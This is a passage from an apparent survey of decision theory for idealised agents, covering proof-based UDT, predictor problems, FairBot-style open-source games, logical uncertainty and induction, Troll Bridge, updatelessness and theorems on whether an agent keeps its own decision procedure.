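Suppose action 2 gives a utility of 5, while action 1 gives 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2, and 0 otherwise. With two actions and three possible utilities, the agent asks at most six questions, so it never uses a proof system stronger than PA+5.

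| World | Agent's action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 102 and above | 2 | 5 |

Up to world 100, PA+100 counts as proving everything, so action 1 yields 10 and the agent keeps taking it. In world 101, action 1 no longer yields 10, and from world 102 onwards the agent takes action 2. PA+100 proves only what is true from world 100 onwards, so it can't prove that the agent takes action 2, although the agent does. PA+102 can prove it, but someone could construct the same problem using PA+102.

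The agent loses nothing here, because action 1 yields 0. An example for the second part of the conjecture swaps the two payoffs of action 1, so that it yields 0 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2, and 10 otherwise. Now PA+100 does prove that the agent takes action 2. In worlds 0 to 100, action 1 yields 0, and the agent's systems are too weak to rule those worlds out. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, while a program that always takes action 1 gets 10. This is the earlier trap with a stronger predictor, and testing the better action first no longer avoids it.

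### A predictor that the agent can simulate

In these examples the predictor knows too little about the agent, but Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent does worse because it can learn too much about the predictor. The agent has far more computing power than the predictor, so it can simulate the predictor and find out whether the opaque box is full. It then treats the contents as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can work out by general reasoning that such an agent takes both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets 1,000, whereas a less powerful agent might have got a million.

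This problem is called "agent simulates predictor". The post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* makes it precise and compares it with a similar case in which the agent succeeds. One side uses ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, but can check only proofs up to some length N, while the other uses the weaker system PA with no limit on proof length. The agent searches from the best payoff downwards.

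| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches | ZFC, up to length N | PA, without limit |
| Predictor searches | PA, without limit | ZFC, up to length N |
| What the agent can prove | If it takes one box, the box is full | Whether the box is full |
| Agent takes | one box | two boxes |
| Agent gets | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Both cases rest on a lemma about a program that provably stops within a certain time. ZFC has a short proof that such a program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it returns 1. If PA proves that the program returns 1, then it does, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. If the program returns 1, PA can prove this by following the program's run step by step.

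In the successful case, the lemma applies to the agent. ZFC proves that if the agent takes one box, then PA proves that it takes one box, so the predictor fills the box and the agent gets 1,000,000. ZFC can't prove that either action leads to more than that, so the agent takes one box. PA can verify the agent's run, so the predictor fills the box.

In the other case, the lemma applies to the predictor:

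1. Suppose the box is full. PA can prove this by following the predictor's limited search, so it proves that two boxes pay 1,001,000. The agent takes both.
2. Suppose the box is empty. PA can prove this too, so it proves that two boxes pay 1,000 and one box pays 0. The agent again takes both.
3. ZFC has a short proof of all this. The predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

The cases differ in whether the agent can prove that the prediction will match its action. In the first, ZFC proves that the predictor's system is sound, so the agent can link its choice to the contents of the box. In the second, PA can calculate what the predictor did but can't prove that ZFC is sound, or even consistent, so it can't prove that a prediction of one-boxing would be correct.

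A commenter on the post says that one could defend two-boxing because the agent has no proof that the predictor is reliable, but still finds it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing yields 0 and doesn't prove that it yields 1,000,000. The proved statement is true because the box is empty, but a program that always takes one box would have found it full.

The post's successful agent is an ordinary program that halts, so PA can prove what it does. PA can't do this for an agent that queries an oracle, because it would have to prove that the oracle answered no. *agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* restores the result for modal UDT by strengthening the predictor. The predictor reasons in PA plus all true statements of the form "no number has this checkable property", which include every true statement that something has no proof. It therefore needs a second-level oracle,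 which answers questions about proofs in this stronger system. The predictor can then always work out what modal UDT does, and an agent whose oracle covers ZFC can prove this, so the agent takes one box and gets the million.

Other proposals try to repair the agent. The agents in Slepnev's formal models can't decide to stop thinking. Such an agent could prove that acting on a long proof costs it the million, but its rule would still make it act on the long proof. One proposal lets proofs refer to their own length. The agent and the predictor could then both prove that any choice based on a long proof pays at most 1,000, and the agent would choose a short proof that pays a million. Slepnev replied that he would like a theory that did this automatically, but that his formalization doesn't. Another idea is for the agent to simulate the predictor but not use the result in this one decision. To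 do this, the agent must choose its policy before it makes the deduction.

One can also argue that this is no longer Newcomb's problem. The predictor can follow an agent's general reasoning but not its simulations, so the payoff depends on the agent's method as well as its action. This explains why the optimality theorem doesn't apply, but someone designing an agent would still want it to get the million.

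### The sum-to-ten game

Soares and Fallenstein give an example from Slepnev in which accurate prediction costs the agent money even though the other player proves nothing about the agent. A human and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human knows only that the agent is an excellent predictor, so the human writes 9, reasoning that the agent will foresee this and write 1.

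The agent first looks for a proof that writing some number would get it 10, then 9, and so on down. Since the human writes 9, if the agent writes more than 1, the total exceeds 10 and it gets nothing. The first proof it finds is that writing 1 gets it 1, so it writes 1 and the human gets 9.

This is the correct response to 9. Once the human's number is part of the universe, the problem is transparent and no action pays more than 1. The agent loses because its ability to predict gave the human a reason to choose 9. Against someone who couldn't foresee a 9, the human would be safer writing a moderate number such as 5.

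*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* considers a smaller game in which players write numbers up to 3, and the total may be at most 3. Suppose one player chooses between 1 and 2, and the other predicts the choice correctly with probability p and gives the best reply to that prediction. Writing 1 guarantees 1 dollar, while writing 2 yields 2p dollars on average. Writing 2 therefore pays better when p is above one half, so even an imperfect predictor can lose.

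Commenters there compare the game to Chicken, in which a driver who is certain not to swerve beats one who can see this. A car with a rock on its accelerator would win too. On this view prediction isn't special, because a player who writes down a number, shows it and leaves the room gets the same result. Another commenter objects that the human also predicts correctly, since the agent does write 1. Slepnev replies that the two kinds of prediction differ mathematically, because the human reasons in general terms about how such an agent must respond, while the agent works out the human's actual choice.

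An updateless agent could in principle adopt a policy of refusing to give way to a 9. This would cost it a dollar against someone who writes 9 regardless, but anyone who can foresee the policy would have no reason to write 9. The proof-based agent can't reason this way here, because the human's 9 is already a provable fact when the agent compares its actions.

### Programs that read each other's source code

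If both players are programs that can read each other's code, each can predict the other. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the simplest way for a program to cooperate safely is to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Barasz and colleagues call a program that does this CliqueBot. Two identical CliqueBots cooperate, but if their code differs even trivially, they defect against each other, just as they would against a program that always defects.

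FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. As long as PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It isn't obvious what two FairBots do, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, and mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. Slepnev first proved that they cooperate. Let X say that the first FairBot cooperates and Y that the second does. PA can prove each of these lines:

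1. □Y → X and □X → Y, from the two programs' code.
2. □(X and Y) → □X and □Y, because whatever proves both statements proves each of them.
3. □(X and Y) → (X and Y), from lines 1 and 2.
4. X and Y, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

The programs cooperate because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. The argument doesn't require the programs to have the same text, so they can be written in different programming languages. The result still holds when proof searches are limited, provided the limits are large enough, by Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem.

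FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, even though it would get more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a real fault. Their example is someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect other people. With suitable payoffs, this person is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus, which "cooperates" by not making them sicker, but nobody thinks the person owes the virus cooperation in return.

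Their PrudentBot corrects the fault by adding a second test. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot. The second test needs the stronger system because PrudentBot defects against DefectBot only because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can't prove that no such proof exists. If both tests used PA, PrudentBot couldn't cooperate with itself.

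No program of this kind is best against every opponent, because for any such program there can be an opponent that defects only against it. The problem also arises with opponents that don't target a particular program. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of FairBots, each of which cooperates only on the basis of more consistency axioms than the one before. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with the FairBots far enough along in the series.

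### Does a UDT agent cooperate too?

FairBot is designed to cooperate exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates, whereas modal UDT chooses by comparing payoffs. Their match has the same structure as the Newcomb's problem at the start of this section, where the predictor filled the box exactly when PA proved that the agent takes one box. The four payoffs also come in the same order. So modal UDT doesn't achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot, and if it tests defecting first, it cooperates while FairBot defects.

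In the discussion under *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, one participant says that "Modal UDT is single player only", arguing that two such agents would be unpredictable to each other and neither would find enough proofs to choose an action. A reply cites the FairBot results as a reason to think that a single-agent theory should be enough. The chain of worlds supports each position in a different case. One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two modal UDT agents, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

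| World | Both test cooperating first | First agent tests cooperating first, second tests defecting first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | both cooperate | first cooperates, second defects |
| 1 | both defect | both defect |
| 2 | both cooperate | first defects, second cooperates |
| 3 | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| 4 and above | both cooperate | both take their default |

If the agents test their actions in the same order, they do the same thing in every world. PA can therefore prove that their choices match, even if their code looks quite different, and they cooperate. If they use different orders, each action has led to different payoffs in different worlds by world 4, so neither agent can prove the payoff of any action. If their default is to defect, each gets 1 instead of 2. Consistency axioms don't help when both agents have the same ones, because the pattern then starts in a higher world.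 The order of testing doesn't affect a single agent in a transparent universe, but here a difference in order is enough to prevent cooperation.

Barasz and colleagues are cautious about what FairBot and PrudentBot show. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, because their setup requires a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and possibly enormous computations. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, likewise calls the FairBot theorem a proof of concept.

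### Recent results on open-source games

Much of the newer work concerns proof searches with limits. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) specify a proof system and check their results with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. They also determine what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, a question that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left open in 2022. DupocBot is a FairBot with a limit on proof length, so it defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

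Duclaux and colleagues use axioms that treat "cooperate" and "defect" alike, and neither program refers to payoffs. Swapping the two actions throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DupocBot into CupodBot, so the two must take opposite actions when they play each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, for any proof-length limit they share.

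They also study players who know only part of each other's code. Each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. If a player can always change what its program does without changing what the other side observes, the only stable outcomes in pure strategies are those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. In their experiments, greater transparency let equilibria sustain more cooperation.

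Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that run their opponents' code instead of using proofs. These programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave the same way, so they avoid CliqueBot's fragility. However, a naive version never stops, because each program simulates the other simulating it.

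## Can the method be carried over from proofs to probabilities?

A proof-based agent looks for theorems of the form "if I do a, I get u". In an uncertain world there may be no such theorems, because no action provably leads to a single payoff. If the uncertainty is about a coin with known odds, a designer can have U return the average payoff over both results. But an agent can also be uncertain about mathematics.

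Suppose action 2 pays 3, and action 1 pays 10 if a certain distant digit of π is even and 0 if odd. The payoff of action 1 is a fixed number, but the agent doesn't have time to calculate it and can prove only that it is 0 or 10. If the agent needs a proof of an exact payoff, it takes action 2 and gets 3. A gambler who thought both cases equally likely would value action 1 at 5 and take it.

Fallenstein met this difficulty while looking for a simple model of a program that considers rewriting its own code. Such a program has to judge successors whose behaviour is at the limit of what it can prove. In 2012 Fallenstein proposed assigning probabilities to logical statements, which would also make Dai's "mathematical intuition" concrete.

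### A prior over impossible worlds

The construction uses two enormous numbers, N and a much larger M. Fallenstein chose 3↑↑↑3 for N and 4↑↑↑↑4 for M, in a notation for numbers too large to write out.

1. Let S be the set of all sentences of PA with fewer than N symbols.
2. A logical world is any way of marking every sentence in S as true or false.
3. For each world, join all the sentences it marks true and the negations of all those it marks false into one long sentence. Discard the world if the negation of this long sentence is among the first M theorems of PA.
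4. Give every remaining world the same probability.

The probability of a sentence is the share of remaining worlds that mark it true. Many of these worlds contradict PA, but ruling them out takes theorems beyond the first M. The agent has to treat these "impossible possible worlds" as possible because it hasn't ruled them out.

The bet on π gives a miniature example. Take just three sentences: "the agent takes action 1", "the digit is even" and "the payoff is 10". There are eight ways to mark them true or false, and the rules of the bet refute four of them. These four remain:

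| Agent takes action 1 | Digit is even | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 10 |
| yes | no | 0 |
| no | yes | 3 |
| no | no | 3 |

The average payoff is 5 in the two worlds where the agent takes action 1 and 3 in the other two, so the agent takes action 1. If the first M theorems included a proof that the digit is odd, only the second and fourth rows would remain, and the agent would take action 2.

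Fallenstein's full algorithm also allows for ordinary uncertainty. It receives a list of physical worlds, each with a probability p, a program U that calculates the payoff, and the payoffs U might return. It then takes these steps:

1. List every policy.
2. For each policy m, calculate the probability of "the agent follows m". If it is zero, follow m at once.
3. Otherwise, calculate the value of each policy m as Σ p · u · P(U = u | the agent follows m), summed over all physical worlds and payoffs u.
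4. Follow the policy with the highest value, or the alphabetically first of these if several tie.

Step 2 is a chicken rule for probabilities, and it never applies. One of the logical worlds marks every sentence correctly, and PA never refutes it because PA is sound. If the agent followed m because of step 2, this world would mark "the agent follows m" as true, so the sentence couldn't have probability zero, which step 2 requires. The conditional probabilities in step 3 therefore always exist.

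Every search is finite, so the agent needs no oracle, though no computer could complete the searches. PA can prove which policy the agent follows by tracing the agent's run, but that proof comes after the first M theorems. The probabilities of all the policies the agent rejects therefore come from impossible worlds.

Fallenstein thought the definition of logical worlds was promising but was unsure about the uniform prior, which served mainly as something concrete to prove theorems about. With N fixed, each probability eventually stops changing as M grows, but Fallenstein didn't know whether the probabilities also converge as N grows. Tossing a coin for every sentence and then conditioning on agreement with PA doesn't give such a limit, because the worlds that agree with PA have total probability zero.

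A commenter objected that the proposal avoids the hard part, which is reconciling short proofs that give probabilities with long proofs that give certainty. Fallenstein replied that the aim was only to say what maximizing expected utility under logical uncertainty could mean in principle.

### A simpler theory that takes the logic as given

Fallenstein's *SUDT* (2014), short for "Simple Updateless Decision Theory", leaves logical uncertainty out. A decision problem consists of possible worlds with probabilities, situations in which the agent might have to act, the actions available in each, and a utility for every outcome. A function o(w, π) gives the outcome of following policy π in world w. SUDT chooses the policy that maximizes:

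Σ P(w) · u(o(w, π)), summed over all worlds w

In SUDT, whoever writes down the problem supplies o, which states what would follow from every policy. The agent therefore doesn't have to prove anything, and that is the only reason there can be no spurious proofs. SUDT also assumes that all chance events come before the agent's actions, so it doesn't directly cover a case a commenter asked about, in which Omega tosses a coin because of something the agent did.

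In one of Fallenstein's examples, Omega puts a million people who all want the same thing in separate rooms and tosses a coin that has a one in a thousand chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, Omega asks everyone to say H or T, and the group succeeds if all say H. If it lands tails, Omega asks one person at random, and the group succeeds if that person says T.

If all of them would say H, they succeed with probability 0.001. If k ≥ 1 of them would say T, the probability is 0.999 × k/1,000,000, which reaches 0.999 when everyone would say T. SUDT therefore recommends T. But someone who updates on being asked will put the odds at about 1,001 to 1 in favour of heads, since tails would probably have meant that Omega asked someone else. If this person expects the others to reason the same way, H looks better.

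As with the copies in the red and blue rooms, an agent that chooses one action at a time can get stuck with H, because if just one person switches to T, the chance of success falls from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

A commenter pointed out that a selfish agent might not care about worlds it doesn't occupy, and would then refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. Fallenstein replied that an agent's values are part of the problem specification, and that the theory doesn't have to correct them. One could imitate updating by assigning the same utility to every outcome the agent doesn't experience. But if the agent's choice determines whether it exists, that arbitrary utility affects the choice in a way that updating doesn't explain.

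### Conditioning on something that won't happen

When UDT uses probabilities, it evaluates a policy by conditioning on "my algorithm follows this policy". According to Benson-Tilsen, the problem of spurious proofs then becomes one of conditioning on statements with probability zero. If the agent knows that it won't take action a, then P(a) = 0, and the conditional probability of an outcome is:

P(outcome | a) = P(outcome and a) / P(a) = 0/0

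If a proof-based agent knows it won't take an action, it can prove, for every possible payoff, that the action leads to that payoff. An agent that uses probabilities instead gives the action probability 0, which leaves the expected payoff conditional on that action undefined. This problem is hard to avoid in standard probability theory, which gives probability 1 to every logical truth, including the true statement of what the agent's own code outputs.

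If an agent is slightly uncertain about what it will do, it can divide by the probability of an action it doesn't expect to take, but the answer may still be useless. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects disaster if it goes right, because a damaged agent would also do many other harmful things. If it goes left only for this reason, it hasn't evaluated what would happen if it went right undamaged.

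The natural counterpart of the chicken rule is to immediately take any action whose probability is zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that this may not be enough in a framework that Christiano and colleagues published in 2013, which can assign probabilities to statements about those same probabilities. He doesn't derive the claim, but the likely reason is that the framework settles such statements only approximately. It can give probability 1 to the statement that P(a), the probability of action a, is smaller than any fraction one might name, without giving probability 1 to "P(a) is exactly zero". The agent's beliefs then allow P(a) to be infinitesimal, meaning positive but smaller than every ordinary fraction. The rule wouldn't apply in that case, and it would rule out a probability of zero without ensuring one large enough to be useful.

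### Logical induction

Logical induction (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and others, 2016) is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains it through betting. Traditionally, one argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. This argument assumes that the bookmaker knows exactly what the bettor knows, including everything that follows from it. A bettor who hasn't worked out all those consequences can't meet that standard, so logical induction requires only that the bettor not be easy to exploit. The method works like a market in which simple programs trade shares in statements. The prices serve as probabilities, and new theorems settle the bets as they are proved.

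In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Scott Garrabrant described two obstacles to building a decision theory on this method. One is that an agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take. Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day and takes whichever amount has the higher expected payoff according to the market. A trader with most of the market's money can bet that taking the 10 would pay very little. The agent then takes the 5, which cancels all bets conditional on taking the 10. The trader loses nothing and makes the same bet the next day.

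One remedy is for the agent to explore, taking each action at random on a small share of days. It then learns the value of taking the 10 and nearly always does so. But exploring can be disastrous if some actions are dangerous, and it can mislead the agent because an unpredictable action may have different results from a habitual one. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies for a security job, and the interviewer can foresee habitual theft but not a single random theft. Stealing looks profitable when the applicant tries it at random, but an applicant with a policy of stealing wouldn't get the job.

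The same thing happens in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor has exactly the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent receives the 5 or the 10, whichever it takes, plus 100 times the probability that the predictor gave to its taking the 5. An agent that habitually takes the 5 gets about 105, and one that habitually takes the 10 gets about 10. But on any given day the agent can look up the prediction, and exploring doesn't change it. Taking the 10 therefore always appears to be worth 5 more, and the agent learns to take it.

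A commenter replied that the ordinary five-and-ten problem has a simpler solution. If the market's prices are consistent with basic logic and give probability 1 to everything already proved, the agent chooses correctly without exploring. Garrabrant's difficulty remains for problems where the agent can't prove the payoffs and has to learn them from experience.

### An agent better off not knowing

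The other obstacle concerns facts the agent has deduced. Demski and Garrabrant introduce the idea with a card game. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. She loses p² dollars. If she shows low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob knows that any card she hides is high, so she loses 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, she always loses 25 cents. Her best policy is therefore to hide a low card, even though showing it would cost her nothing.

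In Garrabrant's problem, the secret is a mathematical fact. A bit b is either 0 or 1, and the agent has worked out which. The predictor is much more powerful than the agent in every other way but doesn't yet know b, and considers both values equally likely. The agent takes 5 or 10. If b is 1, it also receives a large reward if the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 had b been 0. With a reward of 100, the policies compare as follows:

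| Policy | If b is 0 | If b is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always take the 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| 5 if b is 0, 10 if b is 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| 10 if b is 0, 5 if b is 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

An agent that uses what it knows about b always takes the 10, so it averages 10. If b is 0, it gains nothing from the prediction. If b is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done had b been 0. If it had never worked out b, it would have had to act the same way in both cases, and taking the 5 would have earned it an average of 55. So it would rather not have learned b, and beforehand it would have wanted to bind itself to taking the 5.

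For an ordinary coin toss, UDT avoids this by going back to the prior and choosing a policy. But logical induction has no suitable prior, because its early prices can be almost anything. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a construction that treats mathematical facts as observations and chooses a policy before seeing them. The construction fails because the agent is updateless about which logical theory is true but not about the results of its own computations.

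### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem that affects both agents that use proofs and agents that use probabilities. Abram Demski later explained it through a story in which a troll guards a bridge and blows it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. The agent gets 10 for crossing if PA is consistent, −10 for crossing if it isn't, and 0 for staying.

Suppose an agent crosses if PA proves that crossing yields 10, and otherwise stays. Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

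1. Suppose PA proves X, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10. PA can check that proof, so it also proves that the agent crosses.
3. PA therefore proves that the payoff is both 10 and −10, which makes it inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. So if PA proves X, X is true.
5. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves X.

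The agent stays and gets 0, although the bridge was safe. Demski doesn't think staying is unreasonable for an agent that needs proof, since it can't prove its own logic consistent. But it troubles him that the agent proves the bridge would have blown up.

One reader objected that the result depends on the details of the agent's code. The order of the search is one such detail, as the chain of worlds shows for modal UDT:

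| World | Tests crossing first | Tests staying first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | crosses, −10 | stays, 0 |
| 1 and above | stays, 0 | crosses, 10 |

An agent that tests staying first would stay if PA were inconsistent, so PA can prove that crossing yields 10. An agent that tests crossing first also crosses safely if it has the axiom ¬□⊥. Demski answers this kind of objection by saying that one can adapt the troll to the agent. Here, a troll that blows up the bridge if □□⊥ is true keeps both agents from crossing, even though □□⊥ is false and the bridge is safe.

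The result is harder to excuse in the version with probabilities. This agent gives probability zero to anything PA refutes. If crossing has probability zero, it crosses at once, and if staying has probability zero, it stays. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if the two payoffs are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because crossing has probability zero. X is the same statement as before.

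1. Suppose PA proves X. Then the expected payoff of crossing, if it has one, is −10, which is worse than staying.
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway. It must have done so because crossing had probability zero.
3. The troll then blows up the bridge, so X is true.
4. PA proves that if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.

The agent therefore values crossing at −10 and stays. It would stay even if the explosion's payoff were only −0.000001, because it is certain that crossing would cause the explosion and so gives no weight to the possible gain of 10.

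Some readers defended the agent. One argued that it correctly infers that it would cross only if its reasoning were faulty. Another replied that this inference makes sense for an outside observer who sees the agent start to cross, but not for an agent deciding whether to cross. Demski agreed, and compared the mistake to that of a chess player who rejects a good move because he thinks only a weak player would make it and expects to play badly after it. He conceded that a foolish-looking move can be evidence of foolish moves to come. The reasoning becomes circular when the expected blunders are the only reason the move looks foolish.

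Another objection was that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to a realistic agent, because such an agent can prove only finitely many things. Demski replied that the argument only requires the agent to accept the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. He says that an exploring agent based on logical induction may cross safely for a long time, then discover the proof and stop crossing, but he doesn't give the derivation. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem also suggests that limiting proof search doesn't by itself prevent such arguments.

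Exploration doesn't help if the troll counts a random crossing as a bad reason. An agent that learns only from rewards, without logical reasoning, can still cross if it starts out optimistic enough. But agents that reason logically need something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, and the troll punishes them for using it.

### How much of its thinking should an agent ignore?

An agent that chooses its policy before doing any mathematics can handle Garrabrant's hidden bit, but it has to rely on beliefs it has barely thought about and may face situations its earlier self never imagined. An agent that acts on everything it has deduced avoids these problems, but it loses the reward for the hidden bit and can do badly against predictors. A designer could compromise by having the agent choose its policy from the beliefs it holds after a certain amount of thinking, but would then have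 to decide how much.

Martín Soto argues in the discussion under his *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that no rule for making this choice works for every set of beliefs. Letting an action depend on later information helps the agent respond well but may also let others exploit the agent. The agent has to weigh these possibilities before it has the information.

The sum-to-ten game shows how the choice depends on the agent's starting beliefs. Suppose that with probability q the opponent writes 9 regardless of the agent's policy, and otherwise foresees that policy and gives the best reply. An agent that adapts to the opponent's number gets 1 either way, because an opponent who foresees this also writes 9. An agent that commits to writing 5 gets 5 if the opponent foresees it and nothing if the opponent writes 9 regardless, for an average of 5 × (1 − q). Committing is better if q is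 below 0.8. Two agents who each expect the other to give way may both commit to 9 and get nothing. Soto expects this kind of failed coordination from agents with different priors.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn something and still react as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed and said his description of agents as afraid to learn was partly a caricature. The agent can learn whatever it likes, but it still has to decide which of its actions should depend on what it learns.

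Another participant proposed an agent that is updateless about observations but acts on all the results of its own computations. This agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it still pays in ordinary counterfactual mugging. It loses when the coin toss is replaced by an unknown mathematical fact, but the participant considered such cases rare and thought the agent could sometimes make commitments by other means, such as building another agent. Soto replied that the line between computation and observation may not be sharp, that other agents may not respect it, and that the agent would have to make its commitments before it had thought enough to choose them well.

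Demski and colleagues use a variant of counterfactual mugging to show that how much an agent should update can depend on the predictor. Omega has a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value, and it first shows the agent some practice tosses. If the real toss lands heads, Omega asks for 10 dollars, and if it lands tails, Omega may pay 100.

- If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing these same practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias. It should pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten practice tosses the estimate is 11/12, so it should refuse.
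- If Omega instead averages over everything the agent might have seen in practice, the agent should ignore the practice tosses and always pay.

Ordinary UDT chooses correctly in both cases because its prior covers all possible tosses. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat its computations the same way, acting as if it had updated unless there is a good reason not to. But it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns something by thinking.

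### Would a UDT agent keep its own decision procedure?

If an agent would change its decision procedure whenever it could, nobody can rely on that procedure to last. Demski and colleagues want to know when an agent would keep its procedure, partly because designers of AI systems want safeguards that a system won't remove. They say that a property "tiles" if an agent with that property isn't motivated to change it.

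In their model, a policy assigns an action to every observation, and some actions modify the agent by fixing what it will do after certain other observations. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. Two of their three main theorems are about UDT1, which chooses one action at a time, and the third is about UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy.

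The theorem for UDT1.1 assumes only that the payoff depends on how the agent effectively behaves, not on whether it modified itself to behave that way. Any policy with self-modification then has an equally good counterpart without it, so UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. The authors find this unsatisfying because the agent makes one enormous choice and never has to trust a later decision. They want an agent that can trust its future self without working out exactly what that self will do.

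UDT1 chooses each action separately, so it can get stuck with a suboptimal policy, as in the red and blue rooms. An agent in that position could gain by rewriting itself as UDT1.1. The second theorem rules this out by also assuming that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. UDT1 then never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The paper acknowledges that this practically assumes the agent's trust in itself instead of explaining it.

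The third theorem gives UDT1 reasons for trusting itself. It has five assumptions:

- A self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one other observation, and can't force further modifications.
- Modifying itself is worth the same to the agent as taking the harmless counterpart while its policy already includes the response that the modification would force.
- If the agent knows only that its second action belongs to the best pair of actions, it expects at least as much as if it knew which action that was.
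- The agent is certain that the action it would choose separately for the second observation also belongs to the best pair.
- The agent is certain that it follows UDT1, though it needn't know which actions UDT1 will choose.

The proof compares a self-modifying action with the best ordinary one. By the second assumption, the modification is worth the same as a certain pair of ordinary responses, so it can't be worth more than the best pair. By the third and fourth assumptions, the agent expects at least as much if it makes its best ordinary choice now and lets UDT1 choose the other action later. By the fifth, it already knows UDT1 will make that choice, so it gains nothing by modifying itself.

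Demski and colleagues consider the third assumption too strong, since it is like knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it. The proofs also use expected payoffs for actions the agent won't take, so they assume that conditioning on those actions makes sense. The theorems show only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to change, so it could still be indifferent.

Demski and colleagues suspect that a more realistic theorem will need a form of logical induction that gives UDT a prior it can use. One obstacle is that a statement describing all of the agent's current probabilities is longer than any statement to which the agent has yet assigned a meaningful probability. Eisenstat proposed constraining the probabilities of these very long statements so that each day's changes count as ordinary Bayesian updates. The constraints still permit strange beliefs, such as certainty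 that tomorrow's probabilities will be the same as today's. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would make UDT1 work in this setting, but they haven't proved it.
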